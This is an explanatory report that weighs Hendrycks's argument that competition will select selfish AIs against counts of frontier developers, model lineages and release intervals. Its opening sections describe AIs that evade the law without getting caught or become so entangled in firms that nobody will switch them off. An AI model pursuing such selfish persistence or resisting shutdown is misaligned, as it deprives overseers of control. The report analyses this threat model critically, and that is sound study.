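# How few frontier AI models compete, how often they are replaced, and whether selection can act on them

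## Why would the number of AI models and generations matter?

A few companies make the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Each company replaces its models with newer versions every few months. A frontier developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest measured capability at a given date.

Successive versions of an AI model look a little like a line of descent, and the comparison between machines and species is almost as old as the theory of evolution. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich trace it to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. The comparison becomes a warning when it is combined with two claims, that competition among AIs works like natural selection among organisms and that natural selection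 favors selfish organisms. Whether the warning applies to today's frontier models depends partly on how many lines of models compete and how many times the models in each line have been replaced.

### Hendrycks's argument

Boudry and Friederich set out to answer the version of the argument in Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. He concludes that, if both claims hold, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. In lecture slides with the same title, Hendrycks (2024) states the second claim without the "may", writing that "natural selection will dominate the selection of the most influential AIs".

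In this argument, "selfish" describes behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, and it requires no intention. A lion that kills a rival's cubs has more cubs of its own, so the tendency spreads without any malice. Hendrycks's AI equivalent is a system so entangled in a firm's daily operations that nobody wants to switch it off. It will outlast a system that is easy to switch off, regardless of either system's goals.

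To show that selection will act on AIs at all, Hendrycks uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970:

1. Variation: individuals in the population differ in their traits.
2. Retention, or heredity: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread at a higher rate than others.

None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to things that people make. Hendrycks's example is the web browser. Internet Explorer lost its users as it fell behind changes in the web, and Microsoft issued its last version in 2022. Microsoft's replacement browser uses the same underlying technology as its rival, Chrome.

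Language models seem to meet the conditions for selection just as easily. Boudry (2025) summarises the case in a popular essay. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini differ from one another, which is variation. GPT-2 led to GPT-3 and then GPT-3.5, which is retention. The market keeps the successful models and weeds out the others, which is differential fitness. Boudry accepts all of this, although he criticises the argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, adds that developers already base their next models on their most successful ones, and that rivals imitate them. Hendrycks counts even a model trained from scratch as meeting the retention condition, because the company reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

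The argument that selection would make AIs selfish depends on competition. An AI agent that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that follows "never break the law". It will sometimes do better for its owner, and owners who want results will adopt it. Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms that make animals cooperate would protect people. Reciprocity works only while humans have something to offer in return, and favouring kin would lead AIs to favour other AIs. Careful developers do not solve the problem either, because someone else can build a less scrupulous agent that outcompetes theirs.

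His evidence that this process has already started is weaker than his reasoning. He points to the chess program Deep Blue, which in 1997 ran on explicit rules that people could inspect, and to the later move towards deep learning, in which systems teach themselves and become harder to understand. He reads this as competition favouring less safe designs. That may be right, but researchers changed their methods because deep learning performed better. The episode shows competitive pressure on engineers, and is much weaker evidence that one population of AIs displaced another because people copied it more often.

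### What Hendrycks claims about speed and numbers

Natural selection usually takes hundreds or thousands of years to change a biological population visibly. Hendrycks expects AIs to change much faster, because what counts is "not absolute time, but the number of generations that pass". He writes that several AI generations could fit into a matter of minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. These figures come from a story he labels hypothetical and speculative, in which AIs already run the development of new AIs and can modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. They do not describe how companies replace models now. Hendrycks also writes in a magazine article, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), that biologists have seen meaningful evolutionary change in fruit flies in fewer than 10 generations.

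The number of generations matters because a modest advantage compounds with each one. Suppose two variants start with equal shares of a very large population, and one spreads 10 percent faster per generation. Its share grows to about 62 percent after 5 generations and about 99 percent after 50.

But the number of individuals also matters. Over ten generations, a cage of 500 fruit flies produces 5,000 individuals, giving selection thousands of births and deaths to act on, while four competing AI models produce only forty.

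Hendrycks expects "many" advanced AIs rather than a single all-powerful one that escapes from a laboratory overnight. He thinks capable AIs will proliferate gradually, that several can work in parallel where one would be a bottleneck, and that armies, companies and individuals will each want versions for their own purposes. He also cites a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher, that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation in the population. He doesn't say how many AIs he means by "many", but the bare condition of variation doesn't require a figure, because two AIs that differ from each other are enough to meet it.

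Hendrycks's argument does depend on the number of AIs when it comes to how strong selection will be, and his conclusion comes close to granting this. It treats natural selection as assured and leaves open only its intensity, which will be high if AIs adapt rapidly, if many varied AIs exist, or if economic or international competition is intense. The paper also describes an optimistic scenario in which one dominant laboratory, "OpenMind", shapes most or all human-level AIs according to its researchers' intentions. Hendrycks finds this scenario highly improbable. Still, it implies that design decides the outcome when there is a single developer, while selection may decide it when there are very many AIs. The paper does not work out the intermediate case of a handful of developers.

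### Selection, drift and deliberate choice

Studying a population of models requires defining what it consists of. A lineage is a line of models from one developer in which each successor inherits weights (the numbers that a network learns in training), data, methods or design goals from the one before. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the population as a finite set of model lineages, whose descendants arise when developers continue from a saved copy of a model, fine-tune it, retrain it with changes, or distil it (train a new model on its outputs).

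A generation is one step from a model to the successor that replaces it. A company can turn one base model, the network produced by the first and largest stage of training, into several releases. Counting releases therefore gives more generations than counting base models.

A trait can become more common in such a population through differential selection, drift or deliberate choice. For example, a town might have four bakeries, two that sell sourdough and two that sell white bread. If customers prefer sourdough and one of the white-bread bakeries loses its trade and closes, sourdough's share rises from two in four to two in three. This is differential selection, in which a population changes because people keep or use variants with some trait more than others. If customers don't care which bread they eat and a burst pipe puts the same bakery out of business, the share rises by the same amount,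 but the cause is drift, a change through chance events unrelated to the trait. If no bakery closes, but a baker whose white bread sells out every morning switches to sourdough because she likes it better, the cause is deliberate choice. The counterpart in AI is a change that a developer designs into a model's successor, whether or not the earlier model was losing to rivals.

In a town with 400 bakeries, half of them selling sourdough, the same burst pipe would move sourdough's share only from 50 percent to 50.1 percent. Other accidents would soon reverse that change, while customers' preferences would keep moving the share in one direction.

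A baker who changes her bread because she is losing customers is also making a deliberate choice, since her decision changed the bread and no bakery closed. Hendrycks would object to the label. In an appendix, he declines to separate artificial from natural selection, because people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive. On that view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. He has a point about the pressure, but a baker can decide to introduce a bread that nobody in town has sold before, do so overnight, and reverse the decision next week. Bakery closures can't do any of this, so merging the two processes hides the part that developers control. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three comparable processes: selection among existing models or agents, learned improvements that later models inherit, and change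 in which the agents themselves direct the search.

### The small-numbers objection

Even if AI development meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, as Hendrycks argues, that shows only that selection can occur. Four lineages can meet the conditions over a few generations, just as a billion bacteria can over thousands. How strong selection is, and whether it determines the outcome, depends on facts that the conditions leave out.

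In the bacterial population, luck averages out over many individuals and small advantages compound over many generations. Neither happens with a few lineages over a few generations. If one of four companies stops making models, a quarter of the lineages disappear, along with every trait their models had, and the reason may be a lawsuit or a failed funding round. A comparison of the survivors with the loser would then show dozens of traits associated with survival, with almost no way to tell which of them had helped. Developers can also change a trait directly from one model to the next by changing the training, and one such change may be larger than any that differences in market success have produced. Such a population still satisfies the conditions for natural selection, but its future may depend mostly on accidents and developers' decisions. If so, the general tendency of natural selection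 to favour selfishness predicts very little about it.

A search found no published work that sets out this objection in full. Hendrycks himself comes nearest, in one sentence of the same appendix. He writes that someone who dismisses natural selection as negligible must argue either that it will not occur or that its intensity will be low, and that low intensity requires slow adaptation, few different agents and little competition. The objector may not need all of these. A few companies could compete fiercely on price, speed or distribution with hardly any effect on how selfish their models are.

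The appendix also gives a stricter statement of the conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and which supports the objection. A trait evolves by natural selection only if it correlates with how much information individuals leave behind and is part of the cause of differences in that amount. The burst pipe doesn't meet the second condition. Such coincidences are common in small populations, so a correlation between a trait and success is weak evidence that selection is acting on the trait.

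As another part of the objection, Boudry and Friederich say that Lewontin's criteria are minimal and that a population can meet them to varying degrees. They rely on Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places evolving populations along several dimensions, including how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. They add that AI companies borrow one another's improvements, which mixes the lines of descent, and that engineers often redesign systems in large leaps. Both practices make natural selection a less useful description. Their central complaint, though, is that people control which AIs reproduce, much as breeders do with dogs. That complaint is not about the number of models or generations.

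The remaining tools come from population genetics, the mathematical study of how traits spread in populations, which researchers have begun to apply to AI. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a population-genetic framework for successive generations of models. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) studies lineages of language models that copy themselves with heritable variation. In the longer lineages, content that affected replication adapted, while neutral content drifted. This confirms that the distinction between selection and drift applies to language models, but these were experimental replicators, not commercial products.

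The objection's weak point is that it counts lineages. bturtel's essay *Darwin's LLMs*, which applies Lewontin's conditions to language models, counts the variants that developers around the world produce through millions of experiments and fine-tunes, and calls the population "already huge". *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) goes further and treats each running AI instance as an individual, so population size measures computing power rather than the number of deployed models. If either is the right unit for selfish traits, "a few lineages" is the wrong description. But a million identical copies of one model do not add variation, so a large population does not settle the matter alone.

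The numbers of models and generations could grow, and Hendrycks says that he is mainly concerned with future AIs. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry agreed with them that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, but thought that they overstated how near it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer with the precautionary principle, by which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That is a reason to prepare for the ecosystem scenario, but it gives no estimate of how strongly selection acts on the models that companies are releasing now.

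## How many frontier developers and model lineages are there?

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the top score on one widely used index of AI capability since March 2023. Including every developer whose best model is less than about a year behind the leader raises the count from three to ten. Weighting developers by size lowers it again, because one or two large firms then count for more than many small ones.

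The index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as mathematics and programming, into a single score. Epoch AI fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a gap of 7 points equals roughly six months of progress at the frontier.

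### Developers that have held the record

Epoch AI's table, compiled on 1 September 2026, marks 23 models as record-setters. Thirteen are on a track for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and ten are on a track for all other models. Some of the ten were not the best model overall when they came out. GPT-4.5 set a record for non-reasoning models in February 2025 with a score of 137.6, but OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. Merging the two tracks leaves 18 record-holders, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two.

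That makes 17 changes of leader. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also counts 17. In eight of them, one OpenAI model overtook another, so the lead passed between companies only nine times.

Releases since then have not added a fourth company. GPT-6 Astra took first place in September with a score of 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By 23 October, Claude Opus 5.5 had tied GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra then became the top two (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

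The count of three record-holders is a bit uncertain because other companies have come very close. xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.9 on its release in July 2025, only 0.6 points below the leader at the time. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for Grok 4 is 145.3 to 148.5, so xAI may have had the best model that month. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was one point behind the leader in July 2024. Records can also disappear when Epoch recalculates its scores. Another edition of the data gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3, which would cancel Anthropic's record of June 2026. A generous count would include xAI and Meta, making five record-holders, but the evidence hardly supports more.

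### Developers close behind the leader

Holding the record is a strict test of which companies compete. Many customers will accept a model slightly worse than the best, particularly if it is cheaper, so the competitors should include companies somewhat behind the leader. The table below shows the best model from each of 13 developers in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Best model | ECI score | Points behind the leader |
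|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 12.3 |
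| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 14.7 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 19.4 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20.0 |

Two developers are within 5 points of the leader, six within 7 points (about half a year), eight within 10 points and ten within 14 points (about a year). Moving the cut-off from 5 points to 7.5 raises the count from two to eight, and the data provide no basis for deciding which cut-off is right. Xiaomi also develops language models but has no score in the table. Epoch AI calculates a score only from results on at least four benchmarks, so the missing score doesn't show that Xiaomi's models are weak.

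The count also depends on the date. Google was more than 5 points behind on 1 September, but in October its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 against the leaders' 169. That release raised the number of developers within 5 points from two to at least three. Scores are comparable only within one edition of the index, though. GPT-6 Astra went from 166 in September to 169 in October, and Epoch warns that scores may shift as new results come in, because it fits all of them together. Epoch has also changed its statistical method, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains.

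Developers can rank differently on another index. The company Artificial Analysis compiles its Intelligence Index from a different set of tests. In the 4 September edition, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch's data from three days earlier put Meta eighth.

The very top of the ranking is steadier. Google led the Artificial Analysis index with 59, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57, while Meta's best model had 50 (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 then took the lead with 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). That lead depends on running the model at its most expensive setting; at a more moderate one, the leading models tie at 62 (thezvi, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). GPT-6.2 Astra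 came first on a new benchmark of commercially valuable work (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). All of these first places went to the same three companies that have held Epoch's record.

The list of leaders is longer for particular kinds of work. Tom's Hardware reports that models from xAI, Meta and Moonshot beat Gemini 4 Carbon on knowledge work, although Carbon led the overall index. A company can therefore be a serious competitor for some customers even if it is well behind on average.

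### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several developers in the lower part of the table publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, copy and modify. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points, up from three months and 7 points in its earlier estimate.

The lag is longer for some abilities. Mantell and Stewart give the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a score of 160 on Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills. That score falls between those of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and GPT-5.5, released in April, which puts the lag at six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. Epoch also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for benchmarks,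 in which case the general index understates the gap.

The four-month lag and 8-point gap in Epoch's main estimate look inconsistent, because gaining 8 points at 14 points a year would take nearly seven months. A likely reason is that the two measure different things. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag from the release of the first closed model to reach the same score. By that method, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 was already out and scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 51 for GLM-5.2, so Zhipu might need much longer than 3.4 months to reach the current leader.

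A three-month cut-off would therefore exclude the typical open-weight developer from the frontier, while a one-year cut-off would include several open-weight developers.

### Weighting developers by size

A plain count treats a company with half the market and a company with a hundredth of it as equals. The effective number corrects for this. It is the number of equally sized lineages that would give the same concentration as the real, unequal ones, and the formula is

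effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where each p is one company's share of the total. Economists will recognise it as the inverse of the Herfindahl index of market concentration.

Suppose five firms have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of all use. The squares of these shares (0.16, 0.09, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025) add up to 0.285. Dividing 1 by 0.285 gives about 3.5, so use is as concentrated as it would be among three and a half equal firms. Five firms with 20 percent each would give exactly 5.

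Small firms hardly affect the effective number. If fifty firms with 0.1 percent each replaced the smallest firm in the example, the plain count would rise from 5 to 54, but the effective number would rise only from 3.51 to 3.54. The largest firm's share also limits the effective number. If one firm has 40 percent, the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.4², or 6.25, however many rivals share the rest. Anyone arguing that the population is large when weighted by use therefore has to show that no company has a large share.

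These shares are invented, but Epoch's table has real ones for time in first place. OpenAI held the record for 1,020 of the 1,267 days between the release of GPT-4 and 1 September 2026 (80.5 percent), Anthropic for 208 (16.4 percent) and Google for 39 (3.1 percent). The effective number is about 1.5, so by this measure the top of the field has been closer to one company than to three, although some of OpenAI's margins were small enough to be measurement error. Time in first place also doesn't measure use, because people keep using models that have lost the record.

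If models are weighted by use, their effective number depends on whether use is measured in revenue or tokens. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word, and developers charge by the token. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), whereas PYMNTS gives a price of $0.10 for Muse Ember, a small Meta model for repetitive tasks. If customers spent the same amount on input to each, the effective number of these two models would be 2 by revenue but barely above 1 by tokens, because Muse Ember would process 80 times as many. Revenue is closer to what keeps a developer in business, while token share is a closer measure of how often a model's behaviour occurs in the world.

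### Why so few developers compete at the top

A large part of the explanation is how capability depends on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. More compute reduces a model's error, but each further reduction takes more compute than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred times as much compute halves the avoidable part of the error. A company with a fixed budget can then train one large model, or a hundred small ones that each have twice the avoidable error. The small models together don't match the large one, because most of them will fail at the same hard problems. So the company puts most of its budget into a single run.

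Biological evolution, by contrast, spreads its resources over a great many individuals that each differ slightly. AI developers try out variations mostly on a small scale. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. A developer that can do this has little reason to train dozens of full-size candidates and keep the best.

Newcomers face the same economics. A model a hundredth of the size would not be at the frontier, so a company needs the chips, data centres and electricity for a full-sized one before it has anything comparable to sell. Staying at the frontier has also become more expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the companies that run the largest cloud data centres have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out, and that demand for running models seems to be growing much faster than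 the supply of computing capacity. A newcomer has to bid for that capacity against companies that already have paying customers.

However, compute alone does not determine how models rank. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5.0 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored about 3 points higher. Epoch labels both estimates speculative, but they would have to be very far off for GPT-5 to have used more compute than Grok 4.

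Catching up also takes much less compute than leading. In April 2026, a little over eight months after GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within half a point of GPT-5's score with about a seventh of its estimated compute. This helps explain why two developers lead the table above and another six are between 5 and 7.5 points behind.

### Entries, exits and abandoned lines

The set of developers has changed a good deal since 2023, mostly below the frontier. Epoch's table for that year includes models from Databricks, MosaicML, Salesforce, Stability AI, Cerebras, Baichuan and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. None of the seven has an entry after May 2024. The highest score among them was 116.8, more than 9 points below GPT-4, so none of them was at the frontier.

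A gap in the table is weak evidence that a company has stopped releasing models. Baidu does not appear in the table, but PYMNTS reports that Baidu published the weights of a new model in November 2026.

Some companies have left the frontier but still release models. Mistral, for example, was 2.5 points behind the leader in July 2024 and 20 points behind in September 2026. Its lineage continues, but it no longer counts as a frontier developer under any of the cut-offs used here.

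New developers also keep entering. xAI first appears in the table in December 2024, Moonshot in July 2025, MiniMax in February 2026 and Thinking Machines in July 2026. Thinking Machines' first listed models were within a year of the leader by the 14-point yardstick. High costs have evidently not kept out well-funded developers, although none of these four has yet taken the record.

Meta's case is harder to classify. Its Llama models were open-weight, and in July 2024 the largest of them was one point behind the leading model. The best Llama 4 model in the table, from April 2025, was 11.6 points behind. Meta set up a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and has no other entry in the table until Muse Spark in April 2026, which was 6 points behind. Customers use Muse Spark through Meta's own service and cannot download it.

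Whether this was one lineage or two depends on what the Muse models inherited from Llama. It makes sense to treat a lineage as ended when its developer says it has stopped making successors, or when about a year has passed without one. A new name alone does not end a lineage. For its Gemini 4 models, Google replaced the Pro and Flash labels with names such as Carbon and Neon, but TecAdmin rightly presents these models as members of one family.

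By this test, Llama has probably ended and Muse is probably a new lineage, because a year passed, a new laboratory took over and Meta gave up open release. Meta may well have reused data and methods, which would be a reason to treat Muse as a continuation of Llama. Either way, the number of developers stayed the same. A company with other income can abandon one line of models and pay for the next, whereas a line of animals that dies out leaves no parent to start another.

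Product names are a poor guide to the number of lineages inside a company. TecAdmin lists eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November 2026. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Models of different sizes from one company also usually share methods and design goals, so counting one main lineage per developer is safer. The clearest exceptions are OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, open-weight lines that the companies publish alongside their closed models. Counting those separately would give the three record-holding companies five lineages in total, and the ten companies within a year of the leader at least twelve.

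## How often does a new generation arrive?

Since August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have each released a new top model about every two months, and Google about every four months. Some published intervals are much shorter, as short as four days, because they combine releases from many companies.

It is easy to confuse four intervals:

- The industry gap is the time between one release and the next by any developer.
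- Release cadence is the time between successive releases in one lineage.
- The base-model interval is the time between newly trained base models in one lineage.
- Tenure is the time for which a model holds the top score.

Only release cadence and the base-model interval measure generations. The industry gap and tenure also depend on how many companies are competing.

### Why the industry gap is not a generation time

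A large maternity ward may deliver a baby every few hours, but a human generation takes more than twenty years. The time between births in the ward depends mostly on how many families live nearby.

AI releases work the same way. If five developers each release a model every 60 days, a new model appears every 12 days on average, but each lineage still takes 60 days to produce a successor. With ten such developers, the average gap would be 6 days, although none of them would release models any faster.

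When developers release at different speeds, their rates add up. A developer that releases every T days contributes 1/T releases a day, so

industry gap = 1 / (1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + … + 1/Tₙ).

Treating the industry gap as a generation time therefore overcounts generations by a factor of roughly the number of developers. In the five-developer example, this method would count 30 generations in a year when each lineage had passed through six.

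### What the published counts measure

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship releases of text and reasoning models by seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. It treats models launched on the same day as one release. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) uses a public tracker of ten developers, which lists 223 releases since 2018, 215 of them from 2023 or later. Software compiled the report automatically, and Keenable doesn't vouch for its accuracy.

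| Average industry gap | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto, seven developers | 38 days | 29 days | 14 days | 8 days |
| Keenable, ten developers | 17.4 days | 6.6 days | 4.3 days | 3.9 days |

The last figure in the Keenable row is the 212 days to the end of July divided by the 55 releases in that period.

Keenable lists 84 releases for 2025, 3.5 times Segreto's 24. Keenable covers three more developers, which would raise the count by about 40 percent if they released as often as the other seven. The remaining factor of about 2.5 must come from differences in what counts as a release. OpenAI alone accounts for 63 of Keenable's 223 entries, far more than its number of flagship models.

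Releases became more frequent in both series. Segreto attributes the industry's pace largely to a "composition effect", meaning that more companies began releasing models. This explains why the industry gap is so short, but not all of its fall, because Anthropic and OpenAI each sped up about as much as the industry did. Between 2024 and 2025, Segreto's industry gap halved, while the gap between Anthropic's own releases fell from 116 days to 55 and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52.

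Segreto also extends the trend, and on that projection the industry as a whole would release a flagship model every day by about 2029. The same kind of extrapolation puts daily releases from Anthropic alone around 2031 and from OpenAI in 2033. Segreto is rightly sceptical of these dates. Part of the recent acceleration came from a decision to ship small improvements when they were ready instead of saving them for an annual flagship, and a company can make that change only once.

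### Release cadence at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The next table covers the top general-purpose line at each of the three companies that have held Epoch's record. It leaves out cheaper models and most specialised ones. Dates up to June 2026 are from Epoch AI. Most later dates are from OpenAI's list of releases, Anthropic's *Announcements*, and two posts by Google executive Koray Kavukcuoglu announcing the public release of new Gemini models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

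| Company | Model | Release date | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| | GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| | GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | mid-November 2026 | about 70 |
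| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 153 since Fable 5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | |
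| | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 154 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 236 |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 28 |

The average step took about 58 days at OpenAI, 66 at Anthropic and 128 at Google. Putting these figures into the formula above gives an industry gap of about 25 days, which is shorter than any one company's average step.

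OpenAI took seven steps in the 392 days from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, an average of 56 days each. Other counts are defensible. Leaving out GPT-5.3 Codex, which was built mainly for programming, gives six steps of about 65 days. Adding GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5 Pro and the small versions of GPT-5.4 to the original seven gives ten steps of about 39 days. Counting only whole version numbers gives one step.

Most of these steps were small. OpenAI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 8.6 points in the five steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or about 1.7 points per step. That is less than the uncertainty in one model's score, since Epoch's interval for GPT-5 runs from 147.3 to 156.3. GPT-5.1 scored 149.8, below GPT-5's 150.0. A company can evidently replace a model without any measurable gain in general capability, perhaps because the new one is cheaper, faster or more pleasant to use.

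Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8 but hardly replaced it. Fable opened a more expensive tier above Opus, and Anthropic kept developing both. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company still advises most users to start with Claude Opus 5.5 and use Fable for harder work. Excluding the 12-day interval raises Anthropic's average interval to 77 days.

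Cheaper tiers can follow a different schedule. Anthropic released version 4.6 of Claude Sonnet, its mid-priced line, 141 days after version 4.5. Sonnet 5 followed 133 days later, on 30 June 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). Someone who used only Sonnet would have seen a new generation about every four and a half months, roughly half as often as someone who always used Anthropic's best model. Segreto's average gap between Anthropic releases in 2026 is only 29 days, probably because it mixes several tiers.

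Google's intervals are the least regular, and its dates depend on what counts as a release. Kavukcuoglu announced Gemini 4 Argon in a post on 30 September, 13 days before it was open to everyone. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) also came 13 days before general access, and in that time selected cybersecurity experts could use the model. The table uses the date of general access because few people can adopt or reject a model before then.

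### Releases since October 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made eight launches between 13 October and 18 November 2026. Only four of them put a new model at the top of a company's range: Argon, Carbon, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The other four added to the release count without adding a generation to the main line. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for operating computers at scale, on 26 October. On 5 November it gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. GPT-6 Cyber succeeds GPT-5.6 Cyber, so it belongs to a side branch with its own generations. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a low-cost model, on 12 November, and Kavukcuoglu introduced the mid-priced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

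OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra alongside a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. OpenAI's list contains 6.1 versions of Sol and Terra but none of Astra, the flagship, so Astra skipped a number. Version numbers are therefore unreliable for counting steps, even within one product line.

Google replaced Argon with Neon in the Gemini app. Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) gives Argon seven weeks there, counting from its announcement in September, but counting from general access it had 36 days. Both models are Google's, so the replacement is weak evidence of which company's models were winning customers.

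### Are the leading companies speeding up?

In June 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick suggested that if AI can improve itself even slightly, the companies benefiting from this should release products and models more and more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the idea on five developers. It counted each developer's major releases since early 2023, excluding minor updates, and then how many fell in the latest four quarters.

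| Developer | Major releases, early 2023 to June 2026 | Releases in the latest four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 4 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 |

SwiftAlerts concluded that Anthropic's yearly release rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while the other three companies were not accelerating. It warned that faster releases could also come from more money, better management or a decision to ship more often.

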